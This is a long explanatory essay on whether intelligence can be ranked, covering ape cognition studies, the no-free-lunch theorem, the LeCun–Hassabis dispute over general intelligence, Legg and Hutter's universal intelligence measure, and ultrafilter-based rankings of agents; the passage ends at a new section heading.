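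The best way to deal with imprecise tests is to repeat them. In *Individual Differences in Great Ape Cognition Across Time and Domains*, Bohn, Völter and colleagues (2026) gave six tasks to 48 chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans in ten sessions over a year and a half. Each ape's stable characteristics predicted its performance better than its group or passing conditions did. The researchers then added the same apes' scores from other tasks. Scores on nonsocial tasks, such as reasoning about quantities, had substantial positive correlations with each other. Scores on social tasks, such as following a person's attention, did not correlate with the nonsocial scores or with each other.

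An ape's score on one reasoning task therefore helps predict its score on another, but not whether it will follow a person's gaze. Imprecise measurement probably doesn't fully explain this, since most of the tasks gave fairly stable results over time. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Like Humans, Great Apes Think Differently From Each Other*, Bohn says that the clusters his team expected from research on people did not appear, and he stresses that the sample was small. Apes may have no general social ability, or these tasks may fail to capture it.

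### Is the test fair to the animal?

Every comparison between species also depends on whether the task suits all of them equally. Gibbons were once thought unintelligent for primates because they did badly at pulling in food tied to strings. In the 1960s the psychologist Benjamin Beck noticed that their long, hook-like hands, which suit swinging from branches, made it hard to pick up a string from a flat surface. When he raised the strings, the gibbons solved the problems, so their earlier results had mostly reflected the shape of their hands.

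Motivation can distort results in the same way. In the 1994 maze, nutcrackers and pinyon jays worked for pine seeds, but scrub jays and Mexican jays got mealworms because they are less specialised on seeds. Giving every bird the same food might have made the test less fair, even though it would have seemed more equal. Some animals are never ranked. Steller's jays bury thousands of seeds on the same mountain, but Balda and Kamil have hardly studied them because they do badly in captivity.

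Kamil and colleagues compare species on very different tasks. A flaw in one apparatus could give a species a false lead, but the same species is unlikely to gain from unrelated flaws in several. Consistent results across these tasks therefore support the nutcrackers' lead in spatial memory more than any one experiment could. This approach works less well if all the tasks share a flaw, such as requiring an animal to stay calm in a small room.

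Unfair tests can create false reversals as well as false rankings, so they are a problem for supporters of the situational argument too. If a gibbon loses to a macaque because it can't grip a string, the result is no evidence that the two differ in their mental traits. The colour and position tests are much better evidence of such a difference, because the birds, the box and the required pecks were the same in both.

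### A label shaped like a human

Making each test fair might not be enough if the idea of intelligence is itself biased. An essay in the magazine *Aeon* argues that people call an animal intelligent when it does something they would need to think about, and that a ranking of species mostly measures how much each one resembles us. Max Planck Institute's *More Than One Cognition* reports a similar complaint from researchers about their own field, that psychologists overvalue human-like abilities and wrongly assume that skills cluster in other animals as they do in people. Bohn's results with apes give some support to the complaint about clustering.

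A reasonable reply is that researchers can test flexible problem-solving without asking how human an animal seems. They can give the animal a problem that neither it nor its ancestors are likely to have met, then change the problem so that the first solution no longer works. A simple example is the test of whether a monkey notices that the reward has moved. The animal passes if it adjusts, even if a person would have adjusted differently.

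This reply gives "flexible" a clear meaning, but people still choose the problems. Apes and humans both rely heavily on their eyes and hands, and so did most of the tasks that ranked great apes first among primates. Researchers could test how much this matters by designing new problems that use smell, hearing and memory for places, and checking whether great apes still rank first.

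## The dispute over whether human intelligence is general

Some AI researchers think humans look like general problem-solvers only because we judge ourselves on problems that suit us. A similar objection applies to ranking primates by intelligence, since great apes came first on tasks that mostly suit animals with good eyes and hands.

In this dispute, an agent's intelligence is general if the agent can handle, or learn to handle, a very wide range of problems. This is different from the general factor, g, which psychologists find by comparing people with one another. Humans could all be good at only the same few things and still differ from one another in g.

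### An octopus and the Moon

In 2017 François Chollet, who created the software library Keras, published an essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which an AI slightly better than people at solving problems designs a better AI, which designs an even better one. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute quoted the essay at length and answered it point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

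Part of Chollet's case was that intelligence depends on the situation. He argued that a brain is one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture, so the brain's intelligence can't increase without limit while the rest stays the same. An octopus, he wrote, is "specialized in the problem of being an octopus", and a human in the problem of being human. He doubted that a newborn human brain placed in an octopus's body on the sea floor would last more than a few days, because it comes prepared for hands that grab and eyes on a moving head. He added that children who grow up outside human culture don't develop human intelligence.

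Yudkowsky agreed that people are not absolutely general, since human minds would be useless in a universe where the past was no guide to the future. But people have walked on the Moon, though evolution never prepared them for it, because the Moon is enough like the Earth that learning from experience works there too. Octopuses can't do the same, and he concluded that humans solve a much more general problem than octopuses do. He granted that the parts of the human brain that control movement might never learn to run eight arms, but answered that people at a console could learn to steer an octopus-like robot, as they learn to drive cars and fly planes.

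Chollet's point about culture weakens the Moon example. No one person could have reached the Moon without thousands of engineers and centuries of written science, so the example compares a civilisation with a single animal. Yudkowsky replied that chimpanzees also depend on their bodies, surroundings and companions, yet humans are still much smarter. This is a good reply to the claim that dependence on a system puts all agents on the same level, but it doesn't establish how much of the gap comes from the brain and how much from what people have built around it.

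### The no-free-lunch theorem in three coin flips

Chollet also drew a mathematical argument from the no-free-lunch theorem. The theorem has several versions, which Wolpert, the mathematician who proved the first ones, summarizes in the survey *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020). If every possible problem is equally likely, all methods of searching or learning perform equally well on average, counting only performance on cases they haven't yet seen.

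An example with three coin flips shows why. You see the first two flips and have to predict the third. A prediction rule gives one answer, heads or tails, for each of the four possible openings (HH, HT, TH and TT), so there are 16 possible rules. The table shows how three of them do on all eight sequences.

| Sequence | Repeat the last flip | Switch from the last flip | Always heads |
|---|---|---|---|
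| HHH | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |
| HHT | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
| HTH | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| HTT | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |
| THH | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |
| THT | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
| TTH | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| TTT | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Number right | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Each opening leads to two sequences, one ending in heads and one in tails. A rule makes the same prediction for both, so it gets one right and one wrong. Each of the 16 rules is therefore right for exactly four of the eight sequences. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give the general result that any method for sorting things into k categories misclassifies, on average, (k − 1)/k of the cases it hasn't seen, which is half for two categories and 90% for ten.

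If all sequences are equally likely, the first two flips carry no information about the third, so a rule that uses them can't predict it better than one that ignores them. Lattimore and Hutter object that someone who assumed this about the colour of the sky would think green as likely as blue tomorrow, even after a thousand years of blue. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) makes the same objection and says the assumption seems absurd for any real situation.

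Wolpert himself says that the theorems are not a reason to treat all problems as equally likely. He uses the assumption as a mathematical tool, and one of his examples shows what follows from believing it. Scientists often choose between methods by holding back some of their data and keeping the method that predicts it best. If all problems were equally likely, a scientist who kept the method that predicted it worst would do just as well on average. Anyone who uses the theorems to argue that minds can't be ranked has to accept this too, and would have no reason to hire a courier with a good record over one with a bad record.

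### When some sequences are likelier than others

Suppose instead that HHH and TTT each have a probability of 1/4, and the other six sequences 1/12 each. Predicting a repeat of the last flip is now right two-thirds of the time, always predicting heads half the time, and predicting a switch one-third of the time. The three rules tied before and now rank in that order, although only the probabilities of the sequences have changed.

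These probabilities come from a natural assumption, that the coin may be biased and that every possible bias is equally likely. The same assumption leads to Laplace's rule of succession, which Yudkowsky used in his reply to Chollet. After M heads and N tails,

probability of heads on the next flip = (M + 1)/(M + N + 2).

Before any flips, the rule gives heads a probability of 1/2. After two heads it gives 3/4, which matches the figures above, where HHH is three times as likely as HHT. After 150 heads and 75 tails it gives about 2/3. The rule has no built-in information about which side the coin favours, so these changes come from the flips.

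But uneven probabilities can favor a different rule, or none. If the alternating sequences HTH and THT were the ones with probabilities of 1/4, switching would be right two-thirds of the time and repeating only one-third. If HHH and HHT were, all 16 rules would still tie, because heads and tails would still be equally likely after every opening. Wolpert therefore warns that you can't justify a method just by showing that real problems are not all equally likely. You have to show that the method suits the common problems.

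Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, worked out exactly when the tie holds for methods that search for the best of many options. In the basic case, the problems must be equally likely and must form a set that stays the same however you shuffle which option gets which value. They found that the sets of problems people care about in practice are unlikely to have this property. They also gave the conditions for uneven probabilities, under which some symmetrical weightings still produce the tie.

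One way to weight problems without favouring one kind is to give more weight to those that a short computer program could generate. A very short program can generate a million heads in a row, while a million random coin flips need one about a million bits long. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) defends this weighting as favouring structure in general over randomness. Lattimore and Hutter proved that some method beats guessing under this weighting, although they call this particular result extremely weak because the advantage may be tiny. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence uses the same idea.

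### Narrow and broad predictors

Yudkowsky arranged four ways of predicting coin flips from narrow to general. The narrowest always gives heads a 73% chance, which is ideal for a coin with that bias and bad for most others. Laplace's rule can learn any bias. A human can learn a bias and also notice a pattern such as HTTHTTHTT. Solomonoff induction, the most general, considers every computer program that could have produced the flips and gives the shortest ones the most weight, but no real computer could run it.

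The table shows how a similar set of rules performs on four coins. "Always heads" is the guess you would make if you gave heads a 73% chance every time. Laplace's rule predicts whichever side has come up more often and guesses at random when the two are tied. The copying rule predicts whatever came up two flips ago. The combined rule looks for a repeating pattern and uses Laplace's rule if it can't find one.

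| Coin | Always heads | Laplace's rule | Copy the flip before last | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73% heads | 73% | 73% | 61% | 73% |
| 7% heads | 7% | 93% | 87% | 93% |
| Fair | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Heads and tails alternate | 50% | 25% | 100% | 100% |

These are long-run success rates. The combined rule dominates each of the others on these four coins, so we can call it the best of the four rules without deciding how much each coin counts. Yudkowsky needed a case like this against Chollet because it shows that one method can be more general than another in a plain sense. Even on the fair coin, where there is nothing to learn, the combined rule does no worse than the others. Yudkowsky likewise argued that broad methods would lose very little if the world turned out to be random.

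If every possible sequence counts equally, the combined rule's average falls to 50%, the same as every other rule's. A figure in *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) illustrates this with curves that have equal areas beneath them. A general-purpose method scores moderately on every kind of problem, while a method that scores high on some kinds must score lower on others.

But breadth doesn't order every pair in the table. Laplace's rule beats the copying rule on both biased coins but loses to it on the alternating one, so which is more general depends on how much each coin counts. Yudkowsky described his ordering as informal and meant it for large differences, and he chose methods that each do nearly everything the one below can do. He showed that breadth can order some pairs, but not that it can order all of them.

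The ranking of the rules can also depend on how you score them and for how long. Laplace's rule does badly on the alternating coin partly because its probabilities are close to 50% but still have to be turned into a guess of heads or tails. If you scored the probabilities instead of the guesses, it would beat the rule that always gives heads 73%. On the first coin, always predicting heads is right 73% of the time from the start, whereas Laplace's rule is right half the time on the first flip and about 70% of the time by the tenth. Yudkowsky allowed for this when he wrote that built-in knowledge gains you little unless your survival depends on the first few flips. A newborn animal's survival may well depend on its first few guesses.

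Strictly speaking, humans don't dominate octopuses, because an octopus is better than any human at controlling eight boneless arms. The pair is like Laplace's rule and the copying rule, where neither dominates the other. But the octopus would rank higher overall only if arm control were given an enormous weight. Humans rank higher under nearly any reasonable choice of weights, which seems good enough to justify calling them more general.

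### LeCun, Hassabis and chess

The dispute resurfaced in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that human intelligence is highly specialised and that its generality is "simply an illusion". He had held this view for some time. In a talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said his team at Meta used the term advanced machine intelligence (AMI) instead of artificial general intelligence (AGI) because human intelligence is itself "quite specialized".

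One of LeCun's examples was chess. To play well you have to explore a branching tree of moves and replies, and people don't have the speed or memory to explore much of it, so computers beat them easily. He also relied on the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation, known as Moravec's paradox, that things people find hard, such as chess and calculus, turned out to be easier for computers than things people find easy, such as walking and seeing. LeCun said computers had mastered calculus decades earlier, but robots still couldn't do what any cat can.

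Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on the social network X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he was impressed by the range of things that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had produced, including science, chess and the Boeing 747. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

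LeCun and three colleagues replied in February 2026 with *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They define universal intelligence as the ability to act intelligently in every environment that a computer could simulate, and general intelligence, in Hassabis's sense, as the ability to adapt to any task a computer could do. They deny that people have either. In their view, Moravec's paradox arises because evolution made people good at whatever survival required, so walking feels simple because we are superb at it, while chess seems like a great intellectual achievement because we are bad at it.

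Goldfeder and colleagues also consider the idea that human intelligence is general because people can learn to specialise in anything, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. Their counterexample is Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the best chess player in history. He is as well adapted to chess as any human has been, yet a program that isn't especially hard to write can beat him. They conclude that people adapt very well to the kinds of task they evolved for and poorly to many others.

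Moravec's paradox is good evidence that people are better than computers at some tasks and worse at others. It is weaker evidence that people are narrow, because someone can be superb at walking, mediocre at chess and still able to learn both. Carlsen's defeats show that there is a limit to how well people can play chess, not that people can't learn it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel similarly argue that an AI system's surprising failure at one task does not, on its own, show that it lacks outstanding general intelligence, and that success on an IQ test doesn't show that it has broad abilities.

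Hassabis's chess example also has a weakness. People invented chess to entertain people, so it isn't surprising that human minds can learn it. The Boeing 747 is better evidence that human intelligence is general, because the laws of aerodynamics don't depend on what humans find manageable.

### What Turing machines leave open

Hassabis supported his claim with computing theory. A Turing machine, which the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936, is an idealised computer that follows simple instructions and never runs out of memory. Some Turing machines are universal, which means they can run any program. Hassabis thinks brains and large AI models come close to this, so they could learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data.

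Even if Hassabis's claim is true, it can't be used to rank agents, because all the agents that pass the test are tied. A home computer from 1985 would also pass if it had unlimited memory and the right learning program. These agents differ in how much time, memory and data they need, but Hassabis sets those limits aside.

Limited time and memory prevent people from mastering some tasks that a Turing machine could do. Suppose a task has 40 yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no answer, with no pattern connecting them. A person would have to memorise about 1.1 trillion answers to master it, which would take about 35,000 years at one per second. If the answer instead always matched the last input, someone looking for simple patterns could find the rule within a few dozen examples.

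Goldfeder and colleagues make much the same objection. They doubt that the brain is close to a Turing machine, and they add that even if it is, people with finite memory, time and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. LeCun illustrates this with vision. For images made of a million black or white dots, there are 2 to the power of 2^1,000,000 ways to sort all possible images into two groups, and the visual system can learn almost none of them.

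This is correct, but it is true of every finite machine. A computer with N bits of memory can hold at most 2^N different sorting rules, so no computer anyone could build would do noticeably better. Counting the rules this way also gives them all equal importance, like the sequences in the no-free-lunch theorem, although almost all the rules are patternless lists that nobody would want to learn. LeCun's count shows that people are not universal, which Hassabis never claimed. An old home computer could be general by Hassabis's standard, and nothing finite could be by LeCun's, so neither standard is much use for comparing a person with an octopus or a chess program.

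### How specialised is too specialised?

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that specialists will beat generalists because resources are limited. If a system spreads a fixed amount of energy over infinitely many tasks, each task gets almost nothing. This argument is separate from the no-free-lunch theorem, which would hold even if energy were unlimited, though they present it as a restatement of the theorem. Their main example of a successful specialist is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. They doubt that an AI that also folded laundry would predict those shapes as well as AlphaFold does.

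The strength of this argument depends on how much the tasks have in common. Suppose ten tasks each take 10 units of effort to learn, so ten specialists would need 100 units in total. If 8 of each task's 10 units go to skills that all the tasks share, a generalist could learn all ten with 8 + 10 × 2 = 28 units. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning one task can help with another, but point out that it can also do harm when two tasks compete for the same part of a system. Only experiments can show which effect is larger for a given set of tasks, and one success with proteins doesn't settle the question.

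They also treat AI models that send each question to a specialised part of the system as a sign that specialisation works better. But such a model is still one agent that can handle a wide range of questions, so a mind can have specialised parts and still be general in what it can do. Cosmides and Tooby likewise thought that people could improvise because they have many specialised programs that work together.

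The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Hassabis accepts that every finite system is partly specialised, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept that people can quickly learn a wide range of things. According to Fortune (2026), Hassabis and LeCun also said separately at Davos in January 2026 that large language models, the technology behind AI chatbots, were not a path to human-level intelligence. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how wide a range must be to count as general.

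Generality is a matter of degree, as it is for many traits that people describe with a single word. Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* compares intelligence with strength. Saying that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than somebody's grandmother means that he would beat her at lifting free weights, using a weight machine and similar tasks. The claim makes sense without a single essence of strength because these abilities are correlated. The comparison works well for large gaps but is less helpful with a weightlifter and a rock climber, because each would win some of the contests and someone would have to decide which contests matter.

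Goldfeder and colleagues run into the same difficulty with their own proposal. They want researchers to aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence" instead of generality. This would be an AI that can learn to outdo humans at anything humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. The idea is close to Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence, except that they refuse to call it general. After enough training on each task, such an AI would outperform people at all human work, so even critics of general intelligence can describe an agent that clearly outranks us.

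They would measure progress towards it by how fast a system learns new skills. But they count only useful tasks, and they leave others to decide which tasks qualify and how much each one matters. Until someone does, their measure can't rank an AI that learns chemistry quickly and languages slowly against one that does the reverse.

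## A measure over all possible environments: Legg and Hutter

If every choice of tasks and weights can be disputed, one response is to include every task and let a mathematical rule set the weights, as Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to do in *Universal Intelligence*. They turned their informal definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula that gives any agent a single score. The range includes every environment that a computer could simulate, which was as wide as they thought reasonable.

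### Agents, environments and rewards

In this framework, an environment sends an agent an observation and a reward, the agent replies with an action, and the cycle repeats. An agent is a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of interaction, so it could be a program or a person pressing buttons. An environment is a similar rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward.

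In one example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best plan is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. With biased coins, a player who keeps count of the results can do better.

The agent's only goal is to collect reward. An environment can reward anything, such as winning a game or solving a puzzle, so this one goal covers many different tasks. The agent often has to work out what earns the reward.

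Which agent is ahead can depend on how long they play. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn, while another explores for 80 turns at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per turn. After 100 turns the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 turns the second leads by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that doesn't depend on when the counting stops, so they admit only environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1, however long the agent plays. How an environment spreads its rewards over time then determines how much early rewards count relative to late ones.

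### The formula

The score, which Legg and Hutter call universal intelligence, is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. The sum covers all environments. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. That length depends on the programming language of the reference machine, the particular computer that runs the program.

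Each extra bit in an environment's program halves its weight, so an environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program. The weights can't all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments and any equal weight above zero would add up to infinity.

Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests reward people for following it. Someone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. An agent that expects simple patterns will be right more often if simple environments count for more.

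A sensible agent can still lose in a particular environment. Legg and Hutter imagine a stranger who points to one banknote after another and hands it over if you say yes. By the thirteenth note, yes is clearly the intelligent answer, but this time the stranger will shoot anyone who says it. A less intelligent person who missed the pattern might say no and survive. Such a case has little effect on an agent's score because the formula averages over environments and gives little weight to this one.

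Legg and Hutter use the formula to rank some simple agents. An agent that acts at random ranks near the bottom. A basic learner ranks higher because it keeps a table of which actions were rewarded after which observations. A learner whose table covers the last two turns ranks higher still, because it can learn to alternate between two actions when only a change of action is rewarded. An agent that also plans a step further ahead does better in an environment like a playground slide, where resting at the bottom brings a small reward each turn and climbing brings none until the agent slides down.

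Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, ranks below the basic learner. It plays superbly, but chess is only one environment, and a fairly complex one, so it counts for little in the total score. Legg and Hutter accept this result because they want to measure general ability. They don't know where a person would rank. Because much of the human brain handles information from human senses, they wonder whether people would score very highly compared with some machine-learning algorithms.

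### How the reference machine can reverse a ranking

For example, if the shortest programs for three environments are 1, 2 and 3 bits long on one reference machine, the environments have weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 in the sum. On a second machine, the first environment's shortest program could be 2 bits long and the second's 1 bit, which would swap their weights.

| Environment | A's reward | B's reward | Weight, first machine | Weight, second machine |
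|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| A's score | | | 0.525 | 0.35 |
| B's score | | | 0.4625 | 0.5875 |

A leads on the first machine and B on the second, although neither agent's behavior has changed. The table leaves out all the other environments, which could share the remaining weight of 1/8. B would overtake A even on the first machine if its average reward in those environments were more than 0.5 higher than A's.

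Changing the machine can alter the weights only by a limited factor. Any universal machine can run another's programs once it has a translator, so switching machines adds at most the length of the translator to each program. But a 10-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of 1,024, and in the table a factor of two was enough to reverse the order.

### Almost any agent can come near the top

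Leike and Hutter (2015) later showed how serious this problem is. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, they prove that for any agent whose behaviour a computer could generate, some reference machine gives it a score as close as desired to the highest possible on that machine. Their proof uses a slightly wider class of environments than the original measure and explicitly gives later rewards less weight.

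Their own example is an agent that does nothing, which can score very well if the reference machine is chosen to favor it. The construction starts with an ordinary reference machine and the weighted mixture of environments it produces. It adds a trap, an environment that behaves exactly like this mixture as long as the agent does nothing, but gives zero reward forever once the agent does anything else. The new reference machine is chosen so that the trap's program is short enough for the trap to outweigh the ordinary mixture by 100 to 1.

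An agent that does nothing earns what it would have earned without the trap. An agent that acts will almost certainly lose all future reward, so it can expect at most about 0.01. Doing nothing is therefore best as long as its expected reward is above 0.01. The best possible agent on this machine will do nothing for a long time, and giving the trap more weight makes that time as long as you like. By the time it acts, the remaining rewards count for so little that the do-nothing agent scores almost as high as the best agent, though both scores may be low.

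Leike and Hutter can also lower the score of AIXI, the agent designed to come first, by changing the machine. AIXI is a theoretical ideal that no computer could run. It considers every environment that fits its experience so far, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. It gets the highest possible score if its weights come from the same machine as the measure's. But another machine could give nearly all the weight to an environment where the reward is zero forever if the agent starts with the action AIXI would choose, and the maximum forever if it starts with any other. If the measure uses that machine, AIXI scores close to 0, while many other agents score close to 1.

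If only a fixed number of turns count, there is even a machine on which all agents get the same score. Every program on it starts with a string of bits that determines which of the agent's actions to reverse. All such strings have equal weight, so the agent's choices don't affect its average score.

The same methods can reverse the order of any two agents that sometimes respond differently to the same history. One environment could reward the first agent's response but not the second's, and the first agent would rank higher under a machine that gave this environment enough weight. The second agent could rank higher under another machine that gave enough weight to an environment rewarding only its response.

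### No agent dominates another

Leike and Hutter also prove that when all computable environments are included, every policy (an agent's complete rule for choosing actions) is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy dominates it. If one agent did dominate another, it would lead on every machine, and the choice of machine would not matter for that pair.

If agent A dominated agent B, the two would have to act differently after some history that both could reach, because otherwise they would always receive the same reward. But an environment can be built that reproduces this history and then gives the maximum reward forever if the next action is B's, and zero forever if it is anything else. B receives more reward than A in that environment, so A does not dominate B.

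This applies to Legg and Hutter's simple learners too. The learner that remembers two turns can do worse than the basic learner, even though it can learn any pattern the basic learner can. At some point the two will act differently, and some environment rewards only what the basic learner does.

For this set of environments, the situational argument's claim that the order of agents changes with the scenario is a theorem, and it holds for every pair of agents that behave differently. The theorem relies on environments that nobody is likely to meet, so it does less damage to ordinary rankings than it might seem to. These environments are like an examiner who gives full marks to anyone who writes what one particular pupil wrote. If we leave them out, dominance becomes possible again, as it was for the best of the prediction rules on four coins. Leaving out only the complicated environments isn't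 enough, because, as Leike and Hutter point out, the ones in their proof are simple enough for the result to hold in much smaller sets.

### Is there a natural reference machine?

Legg and Hutter had already noted that changing the reference machine can change the order of agents. They suggested allowing only simple machines, such as those with few internal states and symbols. They expected switching between such machines to make little difference to highly intelligent agents, and wrote that the order of their simple agents was not very sensitive to natural choices of machine. They admitted that nobody had found an elegant way to single out one machine.

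Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. Judging by their figures, requiring a short translator in both directions between any proposed machine and a standard one would probably not rule out enough machines. With a trap that makes an agent do nothing as long as it expects more than 0.01, the new machine needs at most 7 extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. In the other direction, the translator has to include a description of the favoured agent, which is short if the agent does nothing. The requirement would therefore be better at excluding machines that favour complicated agents than those that favour very simple ones. Someone would still have to choose the standard machine.

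Markus Müller tried to avoid that choice by asking which machines other machines can simulate most easily. He looked for a stable set of probabilities over all machines, but no such set exists.

Legg and Hutter express an expectation about natural machines without defining what those are, so their remarks don't answer the later theorems. The theorems don't refute the expectation, because two agents with very different scores may well keep their order in every programming language that people would think of using. But when two agents are as close as A and B, a difference of one bit can change which is ahead.

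The choice of weights hardly matters in human test batteries, because scores on the tests all correlate positively. Nobody has shown a similar pattern for agents across all computable environments, and the environments in Leike and Hutter's proofs are reasons to doubt that there is one.

### Letting environments vote

In *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, Alexander (2019) proposes a ranking that uses no weights. He objects that Legg and Hutter's measure depends on a reference machine and favours agents that do well in simple environments. An agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that.

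He treats comparing the intelligence of two agents as an election in which the environments are the voters. Each environment counts as a vote for whichever agent earns more reward in it, or as a tie if they earn the same. The size of the difference doesn't matter, just as a chess rating depends on who won, not how easily.

Simple majority voting can fail to rank more than two agents. Suppose a third agent, C, earns 0.5, 0.1 and 0.95 in the three environments from the table. B beats A in two of the three environments, A beats C in two, and C beats B in two, so the votes form a cycle.

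The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can completely avoid this kind of difficulty. His theorem concerns a finite number of voters who each rank three or more candidates, and a rule that turns any set of their rankings into one overall ranking. He required that if every voter prefers one candidate to another, the overall ranking must place that candidate higher, and that the overall order of two candidates must depend only on how each voter orders those two. He proved that a rule can meet both conditions only if it is a dictatorship, in which the overall ranking always follows the preferences of one particular voter.

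In a ranking of agents, the dictator would be a single environment, and Alexander shows why that would be a bad test. In a predictable environment, an agent that repeats a clever agent's recorded actions in order, ignoring whatever it sees, earns exactly the same reward as the clever agent. The two would therefore count as equally intelligent in a ranking based on that environment alone.

### What ultrafilters buy

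Arrow's theorem requires a finite number of voters, but there are infinitely many environments. In 1972 Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann showed that a voting rule for infinitely many voters can meet both of Arrow's conditions without a dictator. Each such rule corresponds to an ultrafilter, which determines which sets of voters are large enough to win. Alexander and Pedersen (2021) explain ultrafilters with four requirements in *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning*.

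- A set with no voters loses.
- A winning set still wins if more voters join it.
- If a set loses, the voters outside it win.
- The voters that belong to both of two winning sets also form a winning set.

The last requirement is odd for an ordinary election, but it prevents circular rankings. If one winning set prefers A to B and another prefers B to C, the voters who belong to both prefer A to C, and they also form a winning set.

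With a finite number of voters, the same requirement leads to a dictator. If environments 1 and 2 form a winning set, and so do environments 2 and 3, then environment 2 must win alone. You can keep splitting the winning set until only one voter is left. With infinitely many voters, this process need not end. Mathematicians call an ultrafilter "free" if no voter wins alone.

Alexander uses a free ultrafilter to build a complete ranking of all predictable agents. The ranking can contain ties but not cycles, and adding a new agent never changes the order of the others. He can also prove general facts about the ranking, such as one about teams of two agents. Each team acts as its first member would if the first observation is an even number, and as its second member would if it is odd. If each member of one such team outranks the corresponding member of another, the first team outranks the second.

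That can fail when the size of each win counts. An agent might do slightly worse than its rival in even environments but far better in odd ones, and so rank higher overall. A team that needed an agent only for even environments would do slightly better with the rival.

### What ultrafilters cost

Mathematicians have proved that free ultrafilters exist and that nobody can give an explicit example of one. Alexander says his method is purely theoretical and useless for concrete calculations.

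We can't learn much about the ranking from tests either. With a free ultrafilter, no finite set of environments can determine which of two agents ranks higher. Even if A beat B in a million environments, reversing all those results would not change their order.

The method also, strangely, ignores whole groups of environments. Alexander proves that a team which acts as one member in even environments and as the other in odd ones always ties with one of them. The ultrafilter counts either the even environments or the odd ones, and the other group has no influence on any comparison. The same is true if we divide environments into those that reward planning and those that don't, so when one agent is better at planning and another is better at everything else, the ultrafilter ranks them by ignoring one of the two groups. Supporters of the situational argument are unlikely to consider that fair.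 Alexander himself calls his rankings "a rather monolithic approximation" of real intelligence.

Different ultrafilters also produce different rankings. Alexander accepts this and suggests the rankings may measure different types of intelligence. He adds that if environments can punish as well as reward, a ranking should depend on how we feel about risk. An agent that stops once it has earned one point avoids later losses but misses later gains. Whether it is more intelligent than an agent that carries on depends on whether we care more about the losses or the gains.

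Even technical details of the framework could affect how agents rank. Alexander and Pedersen asked whether agents keep their order when researchers move them between versions of the framework, for instance from one in which everything is predictable to one that allows chance. They found a condition that would guarantee the same order, then proved that certain pairs of versions can't meet it. Researchers therefore can't assume that the order stays the same, although the proof doesn't show that it changes.

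### Making scores comparable across environments

An easier way around Arrow's theorem is to use more information. His second condition limits a rule to the order of agents in each environment, but a weighted sum also uses how far apart their scores are. With the first machine's weights, A scores 0.525, B scores 0.4625 and C scores 0.394. The ranking no longer goes in a circle, and no single environment determines it.

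This works only if a gap of 0.1 means the same in every environment. Alexander ignores the size of gaps because every environment has a counterpart that differs only in that all its rewards are 10,000 times larger. Legg and Hutter cap the total reward at 1, which prevents rewards from being scaled up without limit but still allows them to be scaled down. If we halve all the rewards in environment 1, A still earns three times as much there as B, but B now leads overall by 0.3875 to 0.3.

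Someone therefore has to say what the rewards stand for. A courier firm can add results from recall tasks and delivery rounds if it measures both by the money they bring in, but an archive that earns its money in other ways would have a different scale.

Philosophers have studied the same problem for other concepts with several dimensions, such as welfare and biodiversity. Brian Hedden and Jacob Nebel argue that overall comparisons can be coherent even when we can measure some dimensions in amounts but can only rank things on others. Justin D'Ambrosio and Hedden study how the meaning of an adjective with several dimensions depends on the way we combine them. On this approach, "more intelligent" can have a definite meaning once we settle how to combine its dimensions. Two people who combine them differently could both use the phrase coherently and still disagree about whether A or B is more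 intelligent.

### Gamez's sum and the problem of testing

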